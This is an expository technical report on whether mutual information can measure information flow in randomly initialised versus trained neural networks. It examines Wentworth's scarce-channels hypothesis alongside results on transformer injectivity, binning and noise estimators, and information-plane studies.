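# Mutual information as a measure of information flow in randomly initialised and trained neural networks

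## What is being asked, and where the question came from

Mutual information measures how much knowing the value of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It comes from the mathematical theory of communication that Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s. Neural network researchers use it to ask how much of a network's input can still be recovered at a given point inside the network, and they often call this information flow.

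One claim about such flows is that almost nothing about the input reaches the output of an untrained network, and that training opens the routes along which information travels. This seems natural to expect, since an untrained network's weights are random numbers that might garble whatever they receive. An argument in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend) rests on this expectation. Whether it is true depends heavily on what "information" means, and mutual information is an awkward measure to use here, though it is the obvious candidate.

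### Entropy, mutual information and processing

Entropy, written H(X), is the average number of bits that a person needs in order to say which value a variable X took. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question to which both answers are equally likely. *Mutual Information, and Density in Thingspace* gives a small case: a variable with eight equally likely states has an entropy of 3 bits, because three such questions single out one state in eight, and a variable with four equally likely states has an entropy of 2 bits. If the four states have unequal probabilities, say 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, a clever questioner asks about the likeliest state first and needs only 1.75 questions on average. The general formula is

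H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over all the values x that X can take. With natural logarithms in place of base 2 the unit is the nat, which is 1.44 bits.

The mutual information between X and a second variable T is the drop in uncertainty about X that comes from learning T:

I(X;T) = H(X) − H(X|T),

where H(X|T) is the entropy that remains in X, on average, once T is known. Suppose X is a number from 0 to 7, each equally likely, written as three binary digits, and a device T reports the first two digits. Before the report there are eight candidates (3 bits) and after it there are two (1 bit), so I(X;T) is 2 bits. Mutual information is zero exactly when the two variables are independent. It is also symmetric and, as TU Berlin's *Mutual Information* lists among its properties, it can never exceed the smaller of the two entropies.

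A second device, S, receives only T's report and outputs 1 if the two digits agree and 0 if they differ, so it carries 1 bit about X. Passing on T's report intact would keep 2 bits, but no design for S could provide 3, because T's report omits the last digit of X. By the data processing inequality, the result of processing T cannot have more mutual information with X than T has. A network is a chain of processing steps, so the inequality applies to every layer after the first.

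Another device scrambles the eight numbers using a fixed random list, so that 0 becomes 5, 1 becomes 2, and so on, with no two numbers sharing a code. The output looks like nonsense, but its mutual information with X is still the full 3 bits, because anyone who has the list can undo the scrambling. The scrambling is injective, meaning that it sends different inputs to different outputs. Mutual information does not depend on how hard the unscrambling is, or on whether any later stage can do it. Much of the later difficulty comes from this property.

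### Layers, random weights and the residual stream

A neural network is a stack of layers. In the simplest design, each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of offsets b, and applies a simple function φ to each result, giving φ(Wx + b). The resulting numbers, called the layer's activations, are the input to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights in many small steps to bring the network's output closer to what the trainer wants.

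Before training, programmers usually draw each of a network's weights at random from a distribution centred on zero with a small spread. In this report, a "random network" is one whose weights still have these initial values. The weights are fixed once drawn, so a random network is as deterministic as a trained one and always produces the same activations for the same input.

Modern language models are transformers, which add a complication. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long vector for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output to it, so the starting vector remains a term in the sum after every layer. Attention layers also mix in information from earlier tokens. In GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and researchers still study, the vector has 768 entries and passes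 through twelve layers.

### Scarce channels

The claim about random networks comes from John Wentworth. Daniel Filan, introducing him on the alignment interview podcast AXRP (*Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, 2022), described him as an independent researcher who focuses on formalising abstraction. Wentworth's wider project concerns what he calls the natural abstraction hypothesis. *Natural Abstractions*, a critical review of that project, states the hypothesis as the claim that many cognitive systems learn to use similar abstractions. The hypothesis matters to anyone who wants to find concepts inside a network that a human would recognise. If true, it would help mechanistic interpretability, which *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes as aiming to understand the computational mechanisms behind networks' capabilities.

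Wentworth describes a natural abstraction as a summary of the information about a system that is still available far away in space or time. In a box of gas, for example, collisions soon scramble the positions of individual molecules beyond recovery, while the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume persist. An observer who looks much later can learn almost nothing except those few quantities, which are also the ones physicists use to summarise a gas.

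In February 2023 he tried to explain why such summaries should turn up inside networks. His post *Scarce Channels and Abstraction Coupling*, published as johnswentworth on the forum LessWrong, contrasts two kinds of system. He illustrates "scarce modules" with a nineteenth-century family of twelve in a home of 500 square feet. Everyone knows what everyone else is doing, and it is hard to wall off a part of the house that interacts with the rest only in limited ways. His example of "scarce channels" is a few hundred fur trappers spread over half of Montana, who are easily isolated but need a lot of time and effort to get a message to one another.

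The hypothesis is that neural networks and babies' brains start out like the trappers, and that a random network "generally throws out approximately-all information by default".

If the parts of a network do not pass information to each other at initialisation, training must tune every part along a long internal channel to pass on the right information. The optimisation this takes should grow roughly with the number of parts in the channel. Channels therefore do not form by chance, and those that do form should be about as small as the training objective allows.

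Wentworth then asks when a channel would improve the network enough for training to build it. He considers two places where the network connects to its environment, for example two pixel positions in a network that generates images. If the two pixels are statistically independent in the training data, a channel between them improves nothing, so training should not produce one. A channel helps only if the two places share mutual information in the environment, and presumably the channel will carry that shared information. When the two places are far apart in the world, they share only the information that survives the distance, which is what natural abstractions are. So the information that travels far inside the network should match the information that travels far in the environment.

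Wentworth claims only that the long-range summaries inside the network also exist in the environment. He notes that the environment may contain other abstractions that the network never picks up. He adds that the same reasoning applies with redundancy in place of distance, so information that appears in many places inside the system should match information that appears in many places outside it.

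The argument depends on the starting hypothesis that a random network passes little information between distant parts. If it already passed plenty, a trained network might carry many long-range signals that training did not have to create, and finding one would reveal little about the environment. A commenter with the username MadHatter, who suspected that transformers at initialisation are short of modules rather than channels, asked what would follow if he was right. Wentworth replied with a different argument, in which the scarce thing would be a reusable part that does the same job in many settings, and the environment would have to present something similar repeatedly before training produced one.

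Wentworth saw a loophole even if the hypothesis is true. Two channels might share parameters so that training can only strengthen both or neither, in which case an unintended channel would form along with the intended one. Evolution, for instance, might select for one particular signal and produce neurons, a general-purpose signalling system that carries many others. He suggested that some derivative of one channel's strength with respect to the other's should reveal such coupling, but said he did not yet know how to define it. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thought that whatever makes channels scarce would make this coupling scarce too. He was more doubtful about the argument's relevance, since ordinary networks have few separate points of contact with the world, and a transformer can bring any two inputs together by changing just two parameters. If he is right, long routes through many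 separate parts are not typical, and the difficulty that the argument relies on is smaller.

Wentworth called the post a "mental model and intuitive story" and said of the hypothesis, "I'm not particularly going to defend that claim here". The post contains no measurements or calculations on a real network. In the comments, Erik Jenner, a co-author of the critical review, objected that some random networks preserve all the information in their input, and MadHatter computed a figure for GPT-2.

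### Three quantities under one name

When MadHatter asked how to test the hypothesis, Wentworth answered that by information he meant mutual information, and that correlations would do as a "quick-and-dirty" substitute. This answer is incomplete because mutual information always relates two variables, and the phrase "the information in a random network" specifies neither. Wentworth made the same point in 2025, replying to Dalcy (2025), *What's the Right Way to Think about Information Theoretic Quantities in Neural Networks?*, when he wrote that the key question is "mutual information of what, with what, given what?" That question has at least three possible answers for a network before and after training.

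The most direct reading uses the mutual information between the input and the activations of a single network, and compares its value with random weights to its value with trained weights. Within each computation, the weights are fixed and only the input, drawn from some dataset, varies. Jenner interpreted the hypothesis this way, which is the closest reading of the phrase "throws out information".

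MadHatter's figure was instead for the mutual information between the activations of a random network and those of a trained network given the same inputs. He used the trained GPT-2 as a stand-in for knowledge of the environment, which Wentworth called a clever idea. The quantity then measures how far the random network's activations reflect what a trained network has learned to represent.

These two quantities can differ, as the three-digit example shows. Suppose the random network is the scrambler, which carries all 3 bits about X, and training turns it into a network that outputs only the first digit. The information about the input falls from 3 bits to 1, although the network is now more useful to anyone who wanted that digit. The random and trained networks share 1 bit of information, since the scrambled code determines the first digit. With the weights of both networks fixed, their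 activations share information only through the input, so by the data processing inequality the shared information cannot exceed what either network carries about the input. A large and reliable value for the shared information would therefore count against the hypothesis. A small value would be ambiguous, because the random network might have lost the information about the input, or training might have led the trained one to discard most of it.

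Another quantity is the mutual information between the initial and final weights, which measures how much the final weights reveal about the random starting point. It has to be defined over many runs from different random starts, because a single run gives only one pair of weight settings. The closest published question is probably in *Computing the Information Content of Trained Neural Networks*, where Bernstein and Yue (2021) ask how much information a learning algorithm extracts from the training data and stores in the weights. Their question relates the weights to the data and does not cover the starting weights.

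Initial weights came up only once in the discussion under Wentworth's post, when MadHatter raised the lottery ticket hypothesis. He said that a random network already contains a subnetwork close to a correct model of the environment, and that learning consists mostly of clearing away everything else. He thought this directly contradicted the idea of scarce channels. Wentworth replied that the "tickets" are subcircuits, which he considered very different from information channels. MadHatter asked what a channel is, if not a subcircuit, but nobody in the thread answered. The debate over random networks is therefore about activations, compared with either the input or a trained network's activations.

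### What a workable measure has to do

To test the hypothesis, we need a finite measure. The three-digit number easily meets this requirement, but activations are usually modelled as continuous quantities, and a real number has infinitely many digits. Dalcy points out that when one continuous variable is a deterministic function of another, their mutual information is infinite. There are exceptions, such as a layer that outputs the same constant for every input. But if the mutual information is infinite both before and after training, comparing the two values can't test the hypothesis.

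The measure must also be possible to estimate from a realistic amount of data. Even if we record only whether each of the 768 entries in GPT-2 small's residual stream is positive or negative, there are 2⁷⁶⁸ possible patterns, about 10²³¹, which is too many for any dataset to show how often each occurs. Researchers get round this by simplifying the activations first. For example, *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) compresses a model's hidden states into summary codes and measures mutual information on the codes. Any such simplification involves assumptions, and the resulting estimate depends partly on them.

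If a measure is finite and can be estimated, it should also differ between random and trained networks because the information in them differs. Geiger (2020), in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers*, reviewed studies that plot how much information each layer holds about the input and about the correct answer during training. Many had reported that layers lose information about the input, which they called compression. Geiger concluded that the plots do not necessarily show a loss of information and often fit a geometric explanation, in which the estimate drops because the activations bunch together in space. This bunching may well be worth knowing about, but it is different from a loss of information, and it could also produce a gap between the estimates for a random and a trained network.

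Finally, the number needs a stated meaning. Entropy, for example, is a count of yes-or-no questions. Dalcy asked Wentworth which theoretical questions a proposed quantity would be the answer to. For scarce channels, the relevant question is how much optimisation it takes before a distant part of the network receives usable information about the input, because Wentworth's argument depends on this. The scrambler delivers all 3 bits to the far end, but a part that needed the first digit would still have to learn the list. Maximal mutual information therefore does not show that training had little left to do.

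## Choosing the variables, and why fixed weights give the same answer before and after training

On the most direct reading of Wentworth's claim, only the input X varies and the weights stay fixed, so the activations T at the layer of interest are a function of X. (Wentworth has suggested treating the weights as unknown instead, which gives a different quantity with problems of its own.)

Fixing the weights shortens the formula. By symmetry, for an input with finitely many possible values,

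I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X) = H(T).

The input and the weights determine the activations exactly, so H(T|X) is zero. The mutual information is therefore the entropy of the activations, which is less than H(X) only if at least two different inputs produce identical activations, not merely similar ones.

### Jenner's counterexample

Jenner objected to the scarce channels hypothesis by describing a network in which different inputs never produce the same output. The input, output and hidden layers all have the same number of entries, so the weight matrices are square, and they are random. The activation function φ is bijective, as with tanh, so each of its output values comes from exactly one input value.

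We can recover the input from such a network by working backwards from the output. At each layer, we undo φ entry by entry, subtract the offsets, and multiply by the inverse of the weight matrix. Only the last operation could fail, because some square matrices have no inverse. A two-by-two matrix with rows (p, q) and (r, s) has no inverse exactly when ps = qr. Once p, q and r have been drawn, and p is not zero, only one value of s satisfies this equation, and a draw from a continuous distribution has probability zero of hitting it. Larger matrices also have probability zero of lacking an inverse. Every layer is therefore reversible, so H(X|T) is zero and I(X;T) equals H(X), its maximum possible value.

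Jenner conceded that these assumptions are unrealistic, but he expected the argument to work whenever the hidden layers are at least as wide as the input. If narrower layers did lose information, he thought the cause would be their width, not the random weights. He was unsure about the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so is not bijective. Still, he found it implausible that the choice between ReLU and tanh should determine whether a network's internals mirror the abstractions in its environment. He thought instead that a random network passes information around in a form that is hard to use, and that mutual information does not capture this. Wentworth replied that this was probably correct, at least for networks viewed in the simplest way.

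### Infinite for continuous inputs, H(X) for finite ones

The size of the maximum depends on the input. For a continuous X, as Dalcy pointed out, the mutual information is usually infinite.

*Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* (Amjad and Geiger, 2018) proves this for a broad class of networks, including many that are not reversible. At least part of the input's distribution must have a continuous density. The activation function must either have a continuous slope that is always positive, as tanh and the sigmoid do, or change distances only by factors between two fixed positive bounds, as leaky ReLU does by shrinking negative numbers instead of setting them to zero. Under these conditions, I(X;T) is infinite at every layer for almost every choice of weight matrices, whatever the layer widths. The exceptions, such as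 a matrix of zeros, have zero volume in the space of possible weights.

Infinite mutual information does not mean that the input can be recovered. If a unit adds two independent continuous numbers, the sum has infinitely many digits and so has infinite mutual information with the pair, but the sum is not enough to work out the two numbers. For continuous variables, mutual information therefore does not distinguish a reversible network from one that maps many inputs to the same output. Amjad and Geiger also advise against estimating it from samples when its true value is infinite, because the estimate then "reveals more about the estimator and the dataset" than about the network.

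With finitely many inputs, the mutual information is finite. If X is one of n equally likely items in a dataset, H(X) is log n. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020), a review, explains that a network with invertible activation functions almost surely keeps the n items distinct at every layer, "even if deeper layers have fewer neurons". So for a layer's output T, I(X;T) is log n whatever the weights are. The information about the correct label Y does not depend on the weights either. I(T;Y) equals I(X;Y), because T identifies the item and the item determines the label. The review calls the mutual information in such networks vacuous. Amjad and Geiger describe it as piecewise constant in the weights, since it changes only when two inputs merge or separate. They cite an experiment in which it stayed at the logarithm of the dataset's size throughout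 training.

A network with a single unit can show this. Let the input be three fair bits, so H(X) is 3 bits, and let the unit apply tanh to a weighted sum of them. The eight sums are below for one set of weights that could have come from a random draw and another that training might produce if the task needed only the first bit.

| Input bits | Random weights (0.41, −0.87, 0.26) | Trained weights (5, 0.01, −0.02) |
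|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 0.26 | −0.02 |
| 010 | −0.87 | 0.01 |
| 011 | −0.61 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.41 | 5 |
| 101 | 0.67 | 4.98 |
| 110 | −0.46 | 5.01 |
| 111 | −0.20 | 4.99 |

Both columns contain eight different numbers, and tanh maps different numbers to different outputs, so the unit's single output carries all 3 bits in either case. Two inputs could share a sum only if the weights satisfied one of thirteen exact equations, such as w₁ = w₂ or w₁ + w₂ = w₃. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of satisfying any of them.

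In the right-hand column, the unit appears to output the first bit plus a small residue. Mutual information counts the residue in full, because a gap of 0.01 separates two inputs as well as a gap of 5 does. It would drop to 1 bit only if the second and third weights became exactly zero. Pruning, in which engineers delete small weights, would do that, but ordinary training generally would not.

### Transformers

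Language models belong to the finite case, because a prompt is a sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, up to some maximum length. But Jenner's argument does not carry over directly, because some steps in a transformer are not reversible as operations on arbitrary vectors. Layer normalisation, for instance, rescales each vector and so discards its original length.

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that distinct prompts nevertheless produce distinct activations in GPT-type transformers, where each token's vector depends only on that token and the ones before it. If the initial weights are drawn from any distribution with a density, such as the usual Gaussian or uniform ones, then with probability one no two prompts have the same residual stream vector at the last token after the final layer.

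The proof treats the squared distance between the last-token vectors of two different prompts as a function of the weights. Every part of the transformer is real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes it near any point, so this distance is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the first case. If the prompts differ in their last token, there are weights for which the last vector is just that token's embedding plus its position embedding. If they differ only earlier, one attention head can be set to copy information from the first mismatch to the final position. The weights at which the two prompts collide therefore have no volume. Since there are only finitely many pairs of prompts, the set of weights at which any pair collides has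 no volume either.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) had already proved that transformers are almost surely injective up to each layer at initialisation. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that training preserves this property, which is what matters most for a comparison. One step of gradient descent moves the weights from θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. Except on a set with no volume, this map is locally reversible, so it can stretch or bend a region of weight space but cannot flatten it onto the thin set where prompts collide. After any finite number of steps with sizes between 0 and 1, the weights still have a density, and the probability of a collision is still zero. The result also covers training on small batches, even when an adversary picks them.

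*Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends the theorem by treating each layer separately and including Adam, an optimiser widely used for language models. Wentworth's hypothesis was about what reaches the output, where a transformer turns its last vector into probabilities for the next token. That step is not reversible in general, but *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) extends the injectivity result to these probabilities, arguing that two different inputs still have probability zero of producing the same output distribution.

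The assumptions exclude some cases, such as a collision forced by giving two tokens the same embedding. Activation functions with a kink, such as ReLU, are not real-analytic, and von Strauss places them slightly outside his formal treatment. He also notes that his argument for training does not cover clipped weights or gradients, or low-precision updates. These are common in practice, so for many real models the theorem describes an idealised version of their training.

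### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large text collections and a set of Python code, and compared the last-token vectors that language models produced for every pair, about 5 billion comparisons. They counted two vectors as colliding if they lay within 0.000001 of each other, and found no collisions at any layer of any model they tested. In TinyStories-33M, a very small language model, the closest pair was 0.029 apart after the first layer and 2.793 apart after the last.

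They then took the ten prompts whose vectors lay closest together, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared all the results. This gave over 343 billion pairs per model for GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, and again none collided. No search can cover all prompts. For Gemma3-1B, even single-token prompts form more than 34 billion pairs.

If the 100,000 prompts are equally likely, X has an entropy of log₂ 100,000, or 16.6 bits, and the last-token vector carries all 16.6 because there were no collisions. But these models were trained, and for random weights the evidence is mainly the theorem and one experiment, in which von Strauss trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and tracked how well its vectors separated different prompts. After he corrected for the overall size of the vectors, his measures stayed within a narrow band and showed no systematic drift.

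Nikolaou and colleagues also recovered prompts from the activations. Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the fact that the vector at position t depends only on the first t tokens. It tries candidates for the first token until the model produces the observed first vector, keeps that token, and moves on to the second. Recovering a prompt of T tokens takes at most T times the vocabulary size in trials, and SIPIT uses gradients to try likelier candidates first. They tested it in GPT-2 Small on 100 prompts of 20 tokens, about a tenth of which were random tokens. SIPIT recovered every token, in 28 seconds per prompt on average, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour.

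SIPIT requires the model's weights and the vectors at every position. The theorem implies that the last vector alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for that case to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), which studies the same inverse problem, also treats the difficulty as computational, since injectivity guarantees a single correct answer.

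### What follows for the comparison

Under the theorem's assumptions, the mutual information between the prompt X and the last-token vector is H(X) both at initialisation and after training, for any distribution of prompts. The difference is therefore always zero, and even a perfect estimate of it cannot show what training did. The same is true of the mutual information between the vector and a property Y of the prompt, such as its language or topic, because a vector that identifies the prompt contains all the information about Y that the prompt does.

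MadHatter's quantity, the information that a random and a trained network share, has the same problem. If each network's last-token vector identifies the prompt, each vector determines the other, and the exact shared information is again H(X). Any smaller figure must come from the estimation method or from a different choice of variables.

So the claim that a random transformer throws out approximately all information is false if read literally, with fixed weights and mutual information as the measure, because the transformer throws out none. It keeps even information from far away, since two prompts that differ only in their first token still have different vectors at the last token. However, Wentworth's argument depends on how hard it is to get a usable signal across the network, and injectivity has no bearing on that.

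### Narrow layers, dead units and rounding

Narrow layers are the most obvious feature of real networks that the theorems assume away, but including them does not support the literal claim. For finite inputs they change nothing. The unit in the table combined three inputs into one number and lost no information. For continuous inputs a narrow layer merges inputs, as adding two numbers does, but the mutual information stays infinite.

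ReLU is a better candidate because it discards part of its input. In a layer of n ReLU units with random Gaussian weights and no offsets, each unit's weighted sum for a given nonzero input is equally likely to be positive or negative. Each unit is therefore off with probability 1/2, and the whole layer outputs zeros with probability 2⁻ⁿ. This probability is 1/8 for three units and about 10⁻²³¹ for 768.

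Depth makes losing the signal more likely. In a stack of twenty such layers with three units each, the signal from a given input survives with probability (7/8)²⁰, or about 7%. Very narrow, deep ReLU networks therefore behave as the hypothesis describes, and their mutual information could be low at initialisation. But with twelve layers of 768 units, the chance of losing the signal is only about 10⁻²³⁰. A transformer's residual stream also protects the signal, because a layer that outputs zeros leaves the stream unchanged.

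A ReLU layer can also lose information when some units are on. While the same units stay on, the layer is linear, and if there are fewer of them than input entries, the input can change in some direction without changing the output. In *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer*, Xie (2026) worked out how wide a random layer must be to avoid this for every real input. As the dimensions grow, the probability that the layer is injective tends to zero below a sharp threshold of outputs per input entry and to one above it. Xie proved that the threshold is at least 4 and below 7, and numerical work puts it near 6.698. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (2020) had already shown that injectivity fails below about 3.4. Jenner's network has one output per input entry, so it would stop being reversible if ReLU replaced tanh.

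But Xie's condition is much stricter than a claim about mutual information. With finitely many inputs, two give the same output in a random ReLU layer of n units only if every unit is off for both, which has a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ. With 5 billion pairs of inputs and 100 units, the expected number of such pairs is below 10⁻²⁰. For continuous inputs, *The problem of infinite information flow* (Bian and Bollt, 2025) shows that when one variable is a deterministic function of another, their mutual information is infinite if some part of the output's distribution is spread over a continuum. A ReLU layer with even one unit that is on for a continuous range of inputs usually meets this condition, however many dimensions the layer deletes.

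Finite precision is the most serious of the three. Computers store each activation in a limited number of bits, so H(T) has a ceiling. If GPT-2 Small stores each of the 768 entries in 16 bits, a vector can take at most 2¹²²⁸⁸ values. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so there are more possible 800-token prompts than vector values, and prompts of that length fit in its context window. Some different prompts must therefore produce the same vector, and the theorem cannot hold exactly for the model as a machine runs it.

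The experiments suggest that rounding hardly matters for realistic prompts. Von Strauss rounded the activations of pretrained LLaMA-3 and Qwen models. He saw no collisions at 8 bits and a modest number at 4 bits, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none when they stored the weights in 4 or 8 bits. The two tests differ because rounding the activations merges neighbouring vectors directly, whereas rounding the weights gives another network whose activations can still vary finely. A few collisions lose very little information. If one pair among 100,000 equally likely prompts collides, the mutual information falls by 0.00002 bits.

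Mutual information depends much on the weights only when precision is very coarse. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) sets out that in a binary network, whose units output only 0 or 1, the information is at most one bit per unit. The value can therefore change during training. Researchers who study ordinary networks get a similar effect by rounding the activations into bins when measuring, or by adding noise. *Geometric and Information Compression of Representations in Deep Learning* (2026) proves that the value is finite in networks with continuous dropout noise. The result then depends on the bins or the noise.

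### Conditioning on what is already there

The term "information flow" suggests a different quantity, which measures what one part of a system adds to another. The standard choice is transfer entropy. If U and V are the present states of two parts and V′ is the next state of the second, the transfer entropy from U to V is I(V′;U|V), the information U gives about V′ once V is known. In a network, U could be the activations at one position, V those at another, and V′ the second position's activations one layer later.

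Bian and Bollt proved that transfer entropy has the same problem when V′ is a deterministic function of U and V. It is zero if V alone determines V′, and infinite if, with positive probability, V leaves a continuum of possible values for V′. Bian and Bollt compare two rules for numbers u and v between 0 and 1. One gives the fractional part of u + v, and the other gives the fractional part of 100(u + v). Knowing u and v to two decimal places determines the first result to within 0.02 but provides no information about the second. The transfer entropy is infinite under both rules when u and v are independent and uniform, so it shows whether U has an influence but not how much.

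The theorem requires continuous distributions, and discrete variables can have finite values in between. But in a transformer with finitely many prompts, injectivity makes the finite values uninformative too. Before the first layer, the last position's vector depends only on its own token and position. If the vector after the first layer already identifies the whole prompt, as it did in the collision searches, then it determines all the activations elsewhere in the network. Later inputs to that position add no information, so the transfer entropy into it is zero at every later layer. The measure therefore assigns the entire flow to the first layer, whether the weights are random or trained.

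### Where the value still depends on training

Mutual information starts to distinguish trained networks from random ones when the variable is coarse for a task-related reason. Amjad and Geiger's main example is the classifier's final decision Ŷ, the class whose output unit has the highest activation. With |𝒴| classes, Ŷ has at most log |𝒴| of entropy, so its information about the correct label, I(Y;Ŷ), is finite, and it depends on the weights.

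They illustrate this with two networks whose continuous outputs both have infinite information about the input and complete information about a two-class label. A cut at 0.5 separates the classes in the first network, but leaves equal shares of both classes on each side in the second. When the cut is included in the system, both networks' decisions carry 1 bit about the input, but the first carries 1 bit about the label and the second carries none.

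The same calculation works before and after training. Suppose two classes are equally common and an untrained classifier is right half the time on each. Its decision then contains no information about the label. If training makes it right 90% of the time on each class, its decision contains 0.53 bits. In both cases, the activations just before the decision may contain all the information about the label.

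The cut works because it fixes in advance how someone will read the output. This is uncontroversial for a classifier, whose users already apply such a rule, but I(Y;Ŷ) is then close to a measure of accuracy and describes nothing inside the network. Amjad and Geiger suggest that a decision rule could also be attached to an inner layer. The researcher then has to choose the rule, and a more powerful one will extract more information. Once the rule is chosen, random and trained layers can differ. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, found that a simple decoder recovers different amounts of a layer's input from pretrained and random layers of image networks, and that the gap varies between architectures.

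## Making the quantity finite with bins or noise

Rounding makes mutual information finite by recording only which interval, or bin, each activation falls into. With 30 bins, one unit has at most log₂ 30, or about 4.9 bits, of entropy. Adding random noise to the activations also makes mutual information finite, because inputs with nearly equal activations become hard to tell apart. With either method, the measured value can change during training, whereas exact mutual information stays constant as long as the activations identify every input.

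Both methods require choosing a bin width or noise size, and usually nothing in the network corresponds to that choice. The measured mutual information then depends on how large the activations are relative to the bins or noise.

### How scale changes the score

Suppose two equally likely inputs give a unit the activations 0.41 and 0.43. If 30 equal bins cover the range from −1 to 1, each is about 0.067 wide, and both activations fall into the bin that starts at 0.40. The estimated mutual information between the input and the binned activation is then 0 bits. With bins 0.01 wide, the estimate rises to 1 bit for the same network, because activations 0.02 apart must fall into different bins.

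Suppose the unit is linear or a ReLU, and we multiply its weights and offset by 5 while keeping the wide bins and extending them past 1. Its activations become 2.05 and 2.15, which are too far apart to share a bin, so the measured mutual information rises from 0 bits to 1. But the input was just as recoverable before, because the new activations are the old ones multiplied by 5.

The same happens with added noise. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, the original gap of 0.02 is a fifth of a standard deviation, and a noisy activation carries only about 0.007 bits about which input produced it. Multiplying the weights by 50 widens the gap to ten standard deviations and raises the mutual information to almost exactly 1 bit.

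Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning* that rescaling can even change the score without changing what the network computes. Their example is a linear network with one hidden unit, whose output is w₂w₁X. Dividing w₁ by some number and multiplying w₂ by the same number doesn't change the output. If X is a standard normal variable and the noise on the hidden unit has variance 1, the hidden unit's score is ½ log₂(1 + w₁²). The score is therefore 0.5 bits when both weights are 1 and 3.3 bits when w₁ is 10 and w₂ is 0.1, although the two networks have the same output for every input.

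This matters for comparing random networks with trained ones because training usually enlarges the weights. The weights grew in the networks that Saxe and colleagues trained, and they argue that this growth is hard to avoid in a tanh network. Tanh is almost a straight line near zero, so a tanh network with small weights can compute little more than a linear function and needs larger weights to learn a nonlinear one.

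They analysed the effect in a single unit that receives a standard normal input X, multiplies it by a weight w and applies tanh or ReLU. If pᵢ is the probability that the activation lands in bin i, the score is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. For bins 1/15 wide (30 bins between −1 and 1), the formula gives these values:

| Weight w | Score with tanh (bits) | Score with ReLU (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.1 |
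| 1 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 5.1 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 6.8 |

As the weight grows, the tanh activations first spread over more bins. At very large weights, nearly all of them are close to −1 or 1, and the binned mutual information approaches 1 bit. ReLU has no upper limit, so its positive activations keep spreading over more bins. For tanh, comparing a random weight of 0.1 with a trained weight of 1 would suggest that training had increased the information about X, and comparing 1 with 100 would suggest that training had reduced it, even though the exact activation identifies X in every row.

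### Fitting and compression

The best-known binned measurements come from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They plotted each layer's mutual information with the input against its mutual information with the correct label, on a graph they called the information plane. Their theory, the information bottleneck, holds that a good layer keeps the information it needs to predict the label and discards the rest of the input.

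The inputs were all 4,096 patterns of 12 binary digits, each equally likely, so H(X) was 12 bits. The label was a yes-or-no property of the pattern. The networks had up to seven fully connected layers, which narrowed from 12 units to 2, and used tanh. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided each unit's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1, counted how often each combination of bins occurred, and repeated the experiment from 50 random initialisations.

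Before training, the layers nearest the input kept most of the information about both the input and the label, but the deeper layers did not. The information about the label fell sharply from one layer to the next. Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby describe and plot this pattern but do not give numerical values for the deep layers.

Training then seemed to go through two phases. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. In the second phase, which took up most of the 10,000 epochs, they lost information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this loss compression and attributed it to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which estimates each training step from a small random batch of examples. They argued that once the error is small, the steps are mostly noise, and the resulting random changes to the weights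 remove irrelevant detail about the input. They believed that compression was largely why deep networks do not overfit, which would mean fitting accidents of the training examples and doing worse on new ones.

For almost any weights, each of these tanh layers holds all 12 bits about the input. The bins cause both the low initial scores, which at face value support Wentworth's claim at least for deep layers, and the later decline. A layer of two units with 30 bins each can't score more than 9.8 bits whatever its weights, which explains some of the loss. The rest of the initial loss probably arose because random weights left the deep layers' activations bunched in a few bins.

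### Tanh against ReLU

Saxe and colleagues reran the experiment with the original code and got the same two phases. When they replaced tanh with ReLU, the compression disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer. They found the same contrast between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of images of handwritten digits, where they assumed Gaussian noise instead of using bins. Softsign, which levels off at both ends more gently than tanh, gave mild compression, and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, gave none.

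Saxe and colleagues' explanation, given in the table above, is that tanh units start with small weights, and their activations concentrate in the two end bins as the weights grow. The ReLU result has a similar weakness. To set the bins, they trained the network, found its smallest and largest activations at any epoch, and divided that range into 100 equal bins. Small early activations occupy only a few of these bins, so growing weights would raise the score even if nothing else changed.

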